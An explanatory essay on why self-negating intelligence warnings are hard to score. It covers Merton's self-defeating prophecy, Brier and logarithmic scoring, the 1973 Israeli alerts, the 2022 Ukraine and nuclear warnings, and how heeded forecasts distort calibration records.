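# Self-negating warnings: why strategic advice that governments act on is hard to score

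## What is a self-negating warning?

A self-negating warning is one that prompts action that prevents the event it warned about or makes it less likely. Such warnings are hard to score because the action changes the outcome that was supposed to show whether the forecast was good. The problem is an old one in intelligence work, and it also affects people who forecast epidemics and famines, doctors who predict which patients will get worse, and governments that want to grade an AI system on its strategic advice.

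Suppose an intelligence service tells its cabinet there is an 80% chance that a neighbouring state will attack across the northern border within two weeks. The cabinet calls up reservists, moves two brigades north and asks an ally to send ships. Two weeks pass without an attack, and the neighbour's troops return to barracks. The mobilisation has taken workers out of factories and cost a lot of money, so a parliamentary committee wants to know whether the warning was right.

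A fortnight without an attack doesn't show whether the warning was right. The neighbour may only have been running an exercise. It may also have meant to attack, then given up or waited until spring after seeing the brigades arrive. Jacob Scheidemann, a US intelligence analyst, describes a smaller version in The Defense Post's *The Warning Dilemma*. Officials hear that terrorists plan to attack a concert, so they add police. Nothing happens, and nobody knows whether the tip was bad or the attackers noticed the police.

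### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Intelligence services use the term "consumer" for the official or body that receives an assessment and may act on it. Policy feedback is the effect a forecast has on its own outcome through the decisions people make because of it. If the neighbour really had meant to attack, policy feedback made an attack less likely, and the warning negated itself. A self-fulfilling forecast instead helps to bring about what it predicts. Suppose the neighbour had planned only an exercise, but the sight of two fresh brigades convinced its generals that they had better strike first. The same 80% warning would then have helped to cause the war.

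The American sociologist Robert Merton gave both ideas their best-known statement. In his 1936 essay *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, he argued that a public prediction becomes a new element in the situation it describes and can therefore change how that situation develops. His example was Marx's prediction of growing misery among workers, which encouraged them to organise and so slowed the process Marx had predicted. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) describes a fictional bank that is solvent and well run but fails in 1932 because enough depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent and withdraw their money. Predictions about people can have these effects because people hear them, whereas predictions of the return of Halley's comet, as Merton remarked, have no influence on its orbit.

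Merton gave the opposite case only a footnote in that second essay. He called it the "suicidal prophecy", one that so alters behaviour that it "fails to be borne out". His remark about the bank, that the prophet can cite events as proof he was right all along, applies in reverse to a self-negating warning, because critics can cite events as proof that the warning was wrong.

The sociologist Michael Biggs made the idea more exact in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2011). He counts a belief as self-fulfilling only if a different belief would have led to a different outcome and at least some of the people involved wrongly think the belief simply followed the facts. He leaves out suicidal prophecies for lack of space, noting that they have been little studied, but his test is easy to apply to them. Suppose a cabinet believes a warning of an attack and mobilises, and the mobilisation prevents the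 attack. Had the cabinet not believed the warning, the attack would have come. The misreading is the conclusion that there was never any danger.

The definition depends on the phrase "had it not believed", which is a counterfactual. No one can directly observe what would have happened under an action that nobody took. Biggs describes how psychologists deal with this problem in a school. They convince teachers that some randomly chosen pupils have unusual promise, and a year later compare those pupils with the rest. A cabinet facing an attack cannot make such a comparison because it has no control group.

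### Why warnings are especially exposed

A warning is meant to change events, whereas many other forecasts that change events do so by accident. Cynthia Grabo, who spent 30 years as a strategic warning analyst for the US Department of Defense, argued in *Warning Intelligence* (1987) that a warning is useless if it stays in the analyst's mind. The decision-maker must receive it and trust its source enough to act. She separated tactical warning, which comes when an attack is under way or so close that the attacker cannot recall its forces, from strategic warning, which comes early enough for countermeasures. At its best, strategic warning lets a country forestall the threat altogether, so a service that always achieved this would have a record of predicted attacks that never happened.

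Grabo saw that this hurts a service's reputation, because Pearl Harbor is famous while "a non-event attracts no attention", and hardly anyone can prove that a forecast averted a disaster. McCarthy remarked in 1994 that "most successful warnings appear to be false alarms", a line Ikani quotes in *Beyond the Binary* (2025). Some historical warnings may well have been successes of this kind, though showing it takes archives and a good deal of argument. The earlier a warning arrives, the more its recipient can do about the danger, and the less the eventual outcome reveals about that danger.

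A successful warning can also undermine later ones. Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie, of the Norwegian Intelligence School, argue in KCSI's *Born to Warn* that a warning which works too well can create the impression that intelligence gave a false alarm and that officials wasted money on countermeasures. Services may then grow more cautious about warning, and officials slower to respond. In *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011), the US National Research Council noted that predictions that change the world can become self-fulfilling or self-defeating. It listed this, along with secrecy, among the barriers that keep intelligence agencies from learning from their own work.

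### Two meanings of "warning paradox"

People who write about intelligence use the phrase "warning paradox" for two different problems. One is the problem described so far, in which a successful warning leaves behind only a non-event. The other is that correct warnings go unheeded. An article in The Cipher Brief, by a veteran of nearly three decades in US intelligence, uses the phrase in the second sense. Its main example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. US agencies correctly forecast the invasion and said so publicly in the months before February 2022, yet governments imposed their heaviest sanctions and sent most of their lethal aid only after Russian forces had crossed the border.

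From here on, "warning paradox" means only the problem of the non-event, though that problem is connected to official inaction. One reason the Cipher Brief article gives for inaction is that officials who act on a warning that does not come true face visible personal consequences, while the consequences of failing to act on a correct warning are shared by many people. A warning that prevented its own event looks exactly like one that did not come true. An official who acted wisely may therefore be treated as if they had acted foolishly, and the next official may be less willing to act.

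### How forecasters keep score

Outcome-based scoring grades forecasters by comparing the probabilities they stated with what then happened. Each forecast must give a probability for an event that will clearly either happen or not by some date, such as "There is a 60% chance that troops of state A will cross the border before 1 July." On 1 July, somebody checks whether they crossed. Forecasters call this check the question's resolution.

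Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives fifty events an 80% chance and about forty happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at 80%. Establishing calibration takes many forecasts, because one in five 80% forecasts should fail and a single failure therefore proves little.

The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared difference between each forecast's probability and its outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

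Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Imagine ten border crises, three of which end in war. One forecaster gives a 30% chance of war every time. She is perfectly calibrated, and her Brier score is 0.21. Another says 60% for five of the crises, including the three that end in war, and 0% for the other five. He is perfectly calibrated too, because three in five is 60%, but his Brier score is 0.12, which is better. He has higher resolution, which in the statistical sense means how well a forecaster distinguishes the cases that will end in war from those that will not.

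The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best average score by reporting what they believe. Say a forecaster believes that the chance of an attack is p and reports q. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when q equals p. Other rules that look just as sensible lack this property. If the score were the plain gap, without the squaring, a forecaster who believed 70% would expect 0.42 from reporting 70% and 0.30 from reporting 100%, and would do better to exaggerate.

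That algebra assumes that p stays fixed as q varies, meaning the chance of an attack is the same whatever the forecaster reports. The assumption is reasonable for rain forecasts but false for warnings to a cabinet that can respond with its army. A forecaster who persuades the cabinet can therefore end up with a worse score than one the cabinet ignores.

### The cell that cannot be read

A warning like the one in the invented case is normally a baseline forecast, which describes what will happen if the consumer takes no new action. The consumer may or may not act, and the attack may or may not come, which gives four combinations.

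| After the warning | The attack comes | No attack comes |
|---|---|---|
| **The consumer takes no new action** | The warning was right and went unheeded | The warning looks like a false alarm |
| **The consumer acts** | The warning was right, and the action was not enough | Either the action prevented the attack, or no attack was coming |

In the top row, nobody intervened, so the outcome tests the baseline forecast directly, as far as a single case can. In the lower left cell, the attack came despite a mobilisation and would presumably have come without one, unless the mobilisation provoked it. Ikani recounts that before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli leaders hesitated to mobilise partly because they worried that doing so might encourage Egypt and Syria to prepare for war.

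The lower right cell, "warned, acted, nothing happened", gives almost no evidence about whether the warning was right. Suppose one intelligence service puts the chance of an attack in the next fortnight at 80% and another puts it at 10%. Suppose also that the cabinet does nothing. The chance of a quiet fortnight is then 20% if the first service is right and 90% if the second is, so a quiet fortnight favours the second service by 4.5 to 1. If the cabinet instead mobilises, and this stops nine planned attacks out of ten, the chances rise to 92% and 99%, and the ratio falls to about 1.08 to 1. If mobilisation stops every attack, a quiet fortnight is certain whichever service is right, so it favours neither.

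An attack, by contrast, would be as informative as it would have been without the mobilisation. Its probability is 8% on the first service's view and 1% on the second's, which is still a ratio of eight to one. An attack would therefore still count in favour of the service that warned, but attacks are now much rarer, and the absence of one is almost no evidence for either service.

Other evidence can sometimes help. Scheidemann suggests that analysts record what adversaries do after an alert, such as when a hostile group stops communicating or a suspicious vehicle turns back to its base. Such reactions bear directly on whether anyone meant to attack. He also suggests that agencies note how likely they thought an attack was before they intervened, using the probability scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, a US analytic standard, and add up these figures to show what they prevented.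 These totals are much weaker evidence, because the stated likelihood is what is in doubt, and an agency that habitually exaggerated would appear to have prevented the most attacks.

### Vague wording and unpredictable events

Self-negation gets confused with two other difficulties. Intelligence assessments are often worded too loosely to score, and many of the events they deal with are hard for anyone to foresee. Stephen Marrin, a scholar of intelligence, separates the first difficulty from self-negation in a 2012 article, excerpted in cyberwar.nl's *Reading notes on 'Evaluating the Quality of Intelligence Analysis'* (2013). He writes that many judgments are partly right and partly wrong, and that even an accurate analysis can also become inaccurate when decision-makers use it in time.

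Nobody can score a vague forecast such as "tensions may rise", but better drafting can fix that by specifying an event, a date and a number. The warning in the invented case had all three, and the committee still could not score it.

Unpredictability is a more serious objection to scoring. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, collected analysts' views on whether anyone should measure the accuracy of their forecasts, and some called forecasting a fool's errand in a world full of surprises. If they are right, forecasters of world politics will have poor Brier scores, but the scores will still be fair because bad luck falls on everyone and evens out as forecasts accumulate. Policy feedback is a different problem. If the service told nobody about its warning, the wording would be just as loose and events just as hard to predict, but the warning could no longer affect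 those events by changing policy.

A longer record evens out bad luck, but it does not remove the feedback. Suppose a service issues a thousand warnings at 80%, its government mobilises the army in response to every one, and eighty attacks follow. That would happen if the service was perfectly calibrated and mobilisation stopped nine attacks in ten, but also if the service exaggerated the danger tenfold and mobilisation made no difference. Another thousand warnings would pin down the rate of attacks more precisely, but both explanations would still predict the same rate. Chan concluded in *The Intelligence of Stupidity* (1979) that nobody can assess warning forecasts on accuracy alone, without considering the policy setting in which officials receive and use them.

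## Which intelligence warnings may have prevented what they warned of?

To show that a warning prevented the event it predicted, a historian has to establish that the adversary meant to act and that the warned government's response changed the adversary's mind. Four cases from the past sixty or so years are good candidates, but in each the evidence on at least one of those points is thin.

### Israel's alert of spring 1973

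In November 1972 the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, received reports that President Anwar Sadat of Egypt had ordered his army to open fire along the Suez Canal at the end of December. Israel had held the Sinai peninsula, up to the canal's east bank, since the 1967 war. According to Israel State Archives' *December 1972*, Prime Minister Golda Meir called in her commanders on 1 December. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, told them that the chance of an Egyptian attempt to cross the canal was "close to zero". Egypt did not attack in December, and reports came that Sadat had dropped the plan for the time being.

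Fresh reports arrived in the spring, some of them from Ashraf Marwan, a close aide to Sadat and son-in-law of the previous Egyptian president, who was spying for the Mossad. On 24 April 1973 Zeira told ministers that Egypt and Syria might launch simultaneous air and ground attacks within a month. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF releases Yom Kippur War archives giving insight into decision making* quotes him as calling the likelihood for May "low". Shalom (2024) translates this as "very small" in *The Roots of the “Preconception” before the Yom Kippur War*. Zeira gave no number, and said war was unlikely because Egypt knew its forces were inferior.

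Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, and David Elazar, the chief of staff, readied the army anyway, in an alert code-named Blue-White. Elazar had deterrence in mind. Israel Hayom's *Not by intelligence failure alone* (2020) reports that on 19 April he asked the head of the air force what steps would deter the enemy from starting a war, and was told that Israel already had "as much deterrence as we need". No attack came in May.

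Many people in Israel and the West concluded that the alert had worked. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (*Intelligence and National Security*, 2013) disputes this. It draws on Egyptian memoirs to challenge the claim that Egypt was about to attack in April or May. It also cites minutes of Israeli meetings to argue that the government, general staff and intelligence services did not think war was imminent. According to the article, the measures they ordered were for the medium and long term, and the army called up reservists for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem.

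The article contradicts Zvi Zamir, who ran the Mossad in 1973. *40 Years Later* (Opall-Rome, 2013) reports that Zamir told a conference he had warned too early about May, and it attributes the partial call-up to his warning. Minutes written at the time are usually better evidence than a forty-year-old memory, but they can only show why the Israelis acted as they did. Deterrence depends on what the Egyptians saw, and reservists summoned for a parade may look much like reservists summoned for a war. The Egyptian memoirs therefore matter more to the argument than the Israeli minutes.

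There are other explanations for why Egypt did not attack in May. Matthew Penney, a CIA historian, wrote in *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2012) that a series of negotiations had "seemingly averted" an attack. Henry Kissinger, then the US national security adviser, claimed credit for getting the Soviet Union to make Sadat wait until after a superpower summit in June. The book chapter *We Will be Two Ismails* disputes Kissinger's claim, arguing that Egypt and Syria had already settled on October. In his memoir *In Search of Identity* (1978), Sadat claimed that he had no intention of fighting in May and had staged the war scare to deceive Israel, though a leader who had abandoned a planned attack might prefer to say the same.

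The evidence suggests that Blue-White did not stop an attack, but the warning was not simply a false alarm, because Egypt was preparing for war. Zamir said in 2013 that the Mossad had known the intent but not the date. In an estimate of 17 May 1973, which Penney quotes, the CIA judged that Sadat's threats were consistent both with preparing to fight and with pressing the great powers to arrange a settlement, and that he might feel trapped by the atmosphere of crisis he had created. According to the 2013 article, the alarm also had a solid basis. Israeli intelligence had assumed that Egypt would not fight until it could strike deep inside Israel, and the Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter aircraft that reached Egypt in April met that condition. The government then told the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer, which was roughly when it came.

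Ikani objects to sorting warnings into successes and failures because she wants to allow for warnings that raise preparedness without averting anything. Her objection fits the 1973 alert, which updated Israel's war plans down to division level. Those updates do not establish whether the army was still ready five months later.

### The Ukraine warnings and the date that passed

American and British intelligence services warned their governments of a Russian attack on Ukraine about three months ahead (Copple 2024, *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*). The US government tried to use the warning to prevent the attack. The CIA's director flew to Moscow to deliver the warning in person, officials declassified intelligence at an unusual rate, and Western governments threatened severe sanctions.

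On 11 February 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that Russia could invade Ukraine before the Winter Olympics ended on 20 February, but that the United States did not know whether Vladimir Putin had made a final decision. News outlets reported the same day that Biden had told allied leaders the invasion might start on 16 February. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, who had complained that talk of war was causing panic, declared 16 February a day of national unity. On 15 February the Russian defence ministry announced that some units were returning to base, and the foreign ministry's spokeswoman mocked what she called the failure of Western war propaganda.

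For eight days a reader could have concluded that the Americans were wrong or that their public warnings had deterred Putin. On 18 February Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade. Copple notes that Russian forces set up field hospitals near the border on 19 February and classes this as tactical warning. Russia attacked on 24 February.

The warnings did not prevent the invasion, but they may have delayed it by a few days. In early March the Ukrainian military published papers that it said came from a captured Russian marine unit's plans, approved on 18 January, for an operation to run from 20 February to 6 March. If the papers are genuine, 16 February was never the date for that unit, and the attack began four days late. The New York Times reported that month that, according to a Western intelligence report, Chinese officials had asked Russia not to invade before the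 Olympics were over, which China denied. A delay for China's sake would have nothing to do with the American disclosures, and no Russian document that has come to light shows that the disclosures moved the date. The evidence therefore suggests that the warning was correct but its start date was slightly early, rather than that the warning prevented an attack in mid-February or was a false alarm.

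One warning about Ukraine is much easier to judge. In the Cipher Brief article, a writer who was then running a company's intelligence team says the team put the start of the war within the right 24-hour window. The company responded by moving its staff, which had no bearing on Putin's decision. When the recipient of a warning responds by protecting itself, the forecast can still be checked against the outcome.

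### Fear of a nuclear strike in autumn 2022

In September 2022 Ukrainian forces drove the Russian army out of most of the Kharkiv region. On 21 September Putin announced a partial mobilisation and said that Russia would use all the means at its disposal to defend its territory, and that he was not bluffing. American officials began to worry that he might use a tactical nuclear weapon, a relatively small one meant for the battlefield, if his lines collapsed further south.

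The best-known estimate of the risk that Russia would use nuclear weapons in Ukraine is 50%, but published accounts disagree about what it referred to. David Sanger of the New York Times wrote in March 2024 that the CIA thought the chance might rise to 50% or more if Ukrainian forces broke through and looked able to retake Crimea. Bob Woodward's book *War*, published that October, says the White House treated 50% as the chance at the time, up from 5% and then 10%. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, told the Financial Times in January 2025 that even a rise from 5% to 15% would have been extremely serious. The original assessments remain classified, so nobody outside government can tell which number a scorer should use.

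The government acted on the worry through several channels. Sullivan said on television on 25 September that Russia would face "catastrophic consequences" if it used nuclear weapons, and that Washington had told Moscow so privately. Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, spoke to his Russian counterpart, Sergei Shoigu, on 21 October. Two days later Shoigu called several Western ministers to claim that Ukraine was planning to set off a dirty bomb, which mixes ordinary explosive with radioactive material. The United States, Britain and France rejected the claim and warned Russia against using it as a pretext for escalation. On 14 November William Burns, the CIA's director, met the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service in Ankara to repeat the American warning. By then China's president, Xi Jinping, had publicly opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons in a meeting with the German chancellor.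 Blinken later said he had reason to believe that China had also told Russia directly not to use them.

Russia did not use a nuclear weapon. Warnings may have helped prevent it, since strong ones from a rival and a partner reached Moscow when the danger was greatest, and Burns said in 2024 that the risk had been genuine. But the New York Times reported in November 2022 that, although senior Russian officers had discussed when and how they might use such a weapon, Putin had not taken part in the discussions and American officials had seen no sign of Russia moving weapons into place. Putin had said on 27 October that a nuclear strike on Ukraine would make no political or military sense.

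If Sanger's version of the estimate is correct, the condition attached to the 50% was not met. Russia announced on 9 November that it was leaving the city of Kherson, and it got its troops back across the Dnipro river in fairly good order. Ukraine never threatened to take Crimea that autumn. The fact that Russia did not use nuclear weapons is therefore almost no evidence about whether 50% was a good estimate. It also gives little support to the claim that American messages stopped a strike, because the situation in which a strike was thought likely never arose. Russian records could show whether Putin seriously considered one, but they are closed.

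### The nuclear powers that did not appear

The longest-running case began as a forecast of how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons. During his 1960 election campaign, John F. Kennedy said there were indications that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. At a press conference on 21 March 1963, he spoke of the possibility that in the 1970s "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons". Four countries had tested a nuclear weapon by then. By the mid-1970s, China and India had brought the total to six, and most specialists believed that Israel also had the bomb. The usual count today is nine.

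Kennedy's statements were arguments for policy as well as forecasts, and the policies followed. In February 1963 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, sent him a memorandum titled *The Diffusion of Nuclear Weapons with and without a Test Ban Agreement*, so his officials were already comparing how nuclear weapons might spread in each case. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial test ban that August. After China's first test in October 1964, a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, urged President Johnson to do much more to stop the spread. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. The United States also put pressure on individual allies, and in the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up work that could have led to a bomb.

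Scholars disagree about whether those policies prevented a large increase in the number of nuclear states or whether it would not have happened anyway. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist, argues in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006) that few leaders have ever wanted the bomb enough to order it, with or without the treaty, so forecasts based on technical ability were bound to be too high. Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that policy was important. Sanctions on countries with active weapons programmes have a poor record, but Miller attributes this to selection. Once the United States had made its threats credible in the 1970s, countries that depended on it mostly did not start weapons programmes, so the only countries left to sanction were those with the least to lose. The countries that were deterred do not appear in the list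 of sanctions cases, just as prevented attacks do not appear in a warning service's record.

Unlike the other three cases, this one involves many countries that faced different degrees of pressure. Researchers can compare them, although nobody assigned the pressure at random. There is also direct evidence from inside some of the programmes. The evidence for prevention is strong in Taiwan, at least. Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist there who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States in January 1988, and Washington then forced Taiwan to end its programme.

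Prevention does not fully explain why Kennedy's forecast was too high. Even if pressure were the only reason South Korea, Taiwan, West Germany and Sweden did not acquire nuclear weapons, adding them to the seven nuclear countries of the mid-1970s gives eleven, which is still fewer than fifteen. That assumption is generous, since Sweden's own politics had a lot to do with its decision. Some of the gap between forecast and outcome is policy feedback, and some is probably overestimation. The share due to each depends on how many governments would have started a programme without the treaty, and Hymans and Miller would give very different answers.

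### What can settle the question afterwards

The most useful evidence would be a dated order to attack, a later order cancelling it, and a record of why the leader changed course. Historians seldom have all three. A plan alone shows that the leader intended to attack, but not whether the attack was abandoned or only delayed. Even when a cancellation order survives, the weather, a nervous ally or the warned country's mobilisation could each explain it if no reason was recorded.

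Agents provide the quickest evidence. In December 1972 Israel learned within weeks that Sadat had drawn back, though the archives' account does not give his reason. But the reliability of a report depends on the agent. Zeira maintained that Marwan was a double agent, and he and Zamir were still arguing about it in 2013. Defectors bring firmer knowledge and sometimes documents, as Chang did, but nobody can plan for their arrival.

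Captured papers can settle whether a warning was valid. Grabo describes how Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe in the first months of the Second World War, often at the last minute. Some of the warnings came from the deputy to Admiral Canaris, the head of German military intelligence, through the Dutch military attaché in Berlin. They looked false each time the date passed, but Grabo, with the history of the war available, could say that they were valid when given. She also lists reasons for such delays, including the victim's countermeasures, bad weather and fear that the date has leaked. The warning itself deserves credit for the delay in only some of these cases.

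The papers surfaced within a week or so of the invasion in the Ukraine case, but only after the Allies won the war in the German case. Both sets were captured because an attack eventually came. A deterred adversary keeps his files, so the evidence is hardest to obtain when a warning has worked. A collection of cases built from captured archives will therefore contain many warnings that failed or came early and few that succeeded.

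State archives open slowly and unevenly. The American intelligence agencies finished a preliminary review of their 1973 failure that December, but the public could not read it until 2009. Penney noted in 2012 that researchers still could not see most of the Israeli records. Quandt (2023) found that an imbalance among the available sources still left significant questions open half a century after the war. Of the four cases, only the spread of nuclear weapons has produced inside evidence of a government giving up under pressure, and that evidence covers a few countries out of many. The papers from Ukraine concern the timetable. For May 1973 there are memoirs by people with reputations to protect, and for the autumn of 2022 there is nothing from the Russian side that could settle the question. A committee grading a warning within a year or two should expect to have no such evidence.

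### How the quiet May affected October

When nothing happens after a warning, governments have to decide what that means before the evidence is available, and they usually decide quickly. Israel came to regard the spring 1973 alert as a mistake. Zamir said in 2013 that it had allowed his critics to discount the much more precise warnings he passed on in autumn 1973.

Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War* notes that the Egyptian and Syrian build-up of September and October 1973 looked much like the one in May, which had not led to war. Egypt encouraged the comparison. Copple writes that its army had exercised near the canal every year since the late 1960s, so troops massing there came to seem normal. About a week before the attack, Egypt announced that it was mobilising reservists for the exercise, and then announced the release of 20,000 of them. Sadat had also been threatening war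 since he called 1971 the year of decision. To Israeli intelligence he had become "a case of crying wolf", according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Military Intelligence*. American officials had reached a similar view, and Kissinger recalled, in a remark quoted by The Washington Institute, that Sadat was always making "terrible threats, which he never implemented".

The CIA had good information. A report of 29 September, which Penney quotes, described a Syrian plan to attack the Golan Heights with at least four divisions, all due to be in position by the end of the month. On 4 October the US intelligence agencies still judged a major war unlikely, and the CIA concluded in its bulletin for 6 October, the day the war began, that neither side seemed bent on starting one. One reason Penney gives is that Washington believed negotiation had headed off an attack in May, and so expected both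 sides to back down again. If that belief was wrong, the Americans took false comfort from a prevention that never happened, which was the opposite of the Israeli error but had the same effect.

A last-minute report from the Mossad's Egyptian source put the chance of an attack at 99%. According to Israel State Archives, the source also said the Egyptians were surprised by Israel's lack of response and could not decide whether Israel was confident of destroying their army or had failed to understand what was happening. Ynet's *How Israel’s generals were taken by ‘complete surprise’ in 1973* reports that the Mossad chief, Zvi Zamir, also passed on a proposal to publicise the Egyptian plan, in the hope that Sadat would call off the attack once he knew he had lost surprise. If this had worked, Zamir would have had to explain a second warning that no attack followed. Israel ordered a partial call-up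 on the morning of 6 October, although its plans had assumed that it would do so at least two days before a war. More than 2,600 Israelis died in the war.

It is hard to say how much of this the spring alert caused. Copple blames a fixed idea of what Egypt needed before it would fight. Rezk, in *Re-evaluating the Yom Kippur ‘intelligence failure’*, argues that British and American analysts understood Sadat's intentions well but misjudged what his army could do. The alert did not create Zeira's scepticism, since he had already put the chance of a crossing close to zero in December 1972, but May seemed to confirm it. He had said that an attack that month was unlikely, and when none came his reasoning looked sound, although only his conclusion had been tested. In his memoir, Sadat says Dayan explained after the war that Sadat had made him mobilise twice, at great cost, so he did not take the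 third occasion seriously. The anecdote flatters Sadat, who is its source, but it describes how earlier alerts can lead people to discount a later one.

The discount can be large. In the invented border crisis, one service puts the danger at 80%, the other puts it at 10%, and mobilisation stops nine planned attacks out of ten. A cabinet that trusts the two services equally would put the danger at 45%. If it mobilises and nothing happens, it should lower its trust in the first service only from 50% to 48%. If both services give the same figures in the next crisis, it should estimate the danger at about 44%. A cabinet that treats the quiet as if it had not mobilised will cut its trust in the first service to 18% and put the danger at 23%, about half the risk that its evidence supports.

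## What does a heeded warning do to a forecaster's score?

When a cabinet mobilises after a warning and a quiet fortnight follows, it may lose faith in a good intelligence service without considering that the mobilisation may have prevented an attack. The Brier score doesn't account for this possibility either. How much this distorts the score depends on whether the forecaster gave a baseline forecast or an all-in forecast, which is the chance of an attack after accounting for the cabinet's likely reaction.

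### Scoring a baseline forecast

Let q be the chance of an attack if the cabinet does nothing new, and let r be the share of those attacks that its response prevents. If the cabinet responds, the probability of an attack is q(1 − r). Suppose q = 0.8 and r = 0.6. In a hundred such crises, eighty adversaries would attack an unprepared neighbour. Mobilisation stops forty-eight of them and the other thirty-two attack anyway, so the observed attack rate is 0.32.

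Suppose a forecaster knows q exactly and says 80% every time, which scores 0.04 when an attack comes and 0.64 when it does not. If the cabinet ignores her, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If the cabinet acts on her warnings, the chance of attack falls to 32% and her expected score is 0.32 × 0.04 + 0.68 × 0.64, or about 0.45. That is much worse than the 0.25 that someone with no knowledge of the danger would get by always saying 50%.

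The table adds two more forecasters, who write down their numbers without showing them to the cabinet. All four face the same crises, and the cabinet reacts only to the one who says 80%.

| What the forecaster always says | Expected Brier score if the cabinet does nothing | Expected Brier score if the cabinet mobilises |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 32% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
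| 10% | 0.65 | 0.27 |

A forecaster who gives only a 10% chance of attack is badly wrong about these adversaries, and he has the worst score of the four if the cabinet does nothing. If the cabinet mobilises, he easily beats the forecaster who was right to say 80%, because the Brier score is better for the forecast nearer the observed rate, which is now 32%. A committee that used these scores to choose next year's adviser would pick him over her.

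When a government heeds a perfectly calibrated forecaster's warning, her expected score is qr(2q − 1) higher, and therefore worse, than if it had ignored her. Here q is the probability she gave and r is the share of attacks the response prevents. If q is 0.8, her score worsens by 0.048 for every 10% of attacks prevented, and she scores worse than someone who always says 50% once the response prevents about 19% of attacks.

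The sign of the formula changes when q is below one half. If the danger is 30% and the cabinet's response stops six attacks in ten, an honest 30% forecast scores 0.14 when heeded and 0.21 when ignored. Prevention makes "no attack" more common, and a 30% forecast is closer to that outcome than to "attack". A service that mostly warns of unlikely disasters can therefore gain from being heeded. This gain doesn't reflect skill either, and the service's calibration still suffers, because the events it calls 30% likely happen only 12% of the time.

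Changing the scoring rule does not help. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is better. In the 80% example, her expected score is 0.50 if the cabinet ignores her and 1.17 if it acts, compared with 0.69 for always saying 50%. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out that most work on proper scoring rules assumes a forecast cannot affect its own outcome, as John McCarthy did explicitly in 1956.

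A forecaster who knows how the cabinet behaves can protect her score by understating the risk. Suppose the cabinet mobilises the army only when she puts the chance of an attack at 70% or more. If she reports 80%, her expected score is 0.45. If she reports 69%, the cabinet does not mobilise, the chance of an attack is 80%, and her expected score is (0.69 − 0.8)² + 0.16, or about 0.17. The lower report improves her expected score by more than half but raises the chance of an attack from 32% to 80%.

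### Why more warnings do not separate skill from prevention

The thousand warnings and eighty attacks in the earlier example were consistent with both a well-calibrated service and one that exaggerated tenfold. An attack rate of 32% after warnings of 80% is just as ambiguous. The forecaster's Brier score is the same whether she was right about the danger and the response stopped six attacks in ten (q = 0.8, r = 0.6) or she was overconfident and the response achieved nothing (q = 0.32, r = 0).

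The probability of any particular sequence of attacks and quiet fortnights depends on q and r only through the product q(1 − r), so every pair with a product of 0.32 fits the data equally well. These pairs include a danger of 64% with a response that stops half the attacks, and a danger of 100% with a response that stops 68% of them. More warnings make the estimate of the product more precise, to within about nine percentage points after a hundred and about one point after ten thousand, but they don't separate q from r.

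The record does put limits on q and r. Since q cannot exceed 1, the response cannot have stopped more than 68% of attacks. If mobilisation never provokes an attack, the danger cannot have been below 32%. If a historian could also show that mobilisation stops at least half of planned attacks, the danger must have been at least 64%, and the forecaster was not exaggerating much. But if mobilising raises the number of attacks by 60%, a danger of only 20% also produces an attack rate of 32%, and the warnings were partly self-fulfilling.

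A scorer can learn more when a government heeds some warnings and ignores others, but the two groups may not be comparable. Suppose a forecaster issued several warnings that each put the chance of attack at 80%. The cabinet mobilised after some and ignored others, and attacks followed 80% of the ignored warnings and 32% of the heeded ones. If the two groups were equally dangerous, this would be evidence of both the forecaster's skill and an effective response. But if ministers tended to ignore the warnings with the weakest evidence, the heeded cases were more dangerous than the ignored ones, and the 80% attack rate understates how often attacks would have followed the heeded warnings without mobilisation.

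*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) examines when an analyst can tell how much a computer model's predictions about people affect the outcomes. Such a model usually turns the same evidence into the same prediction every time. The evidence also bears on the outcome directly, so it can be impossible to separate its effect from the prediction's. Similarly, a satellite photograph of tanks at the border raises the service's forecast and is also a sign of real danger. The paper identifies three situations in which an analyst can separate the two effects: when the predictions contain some randomness, when the model has more parameters than it needs, and when its output comes in a few discrete steps. All three require a record of the predictions made at the time, which organisations often fail to keep. None of this helps if the government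 reacts to every warning in the same way, because there is then no case without the response to compare with the rest.

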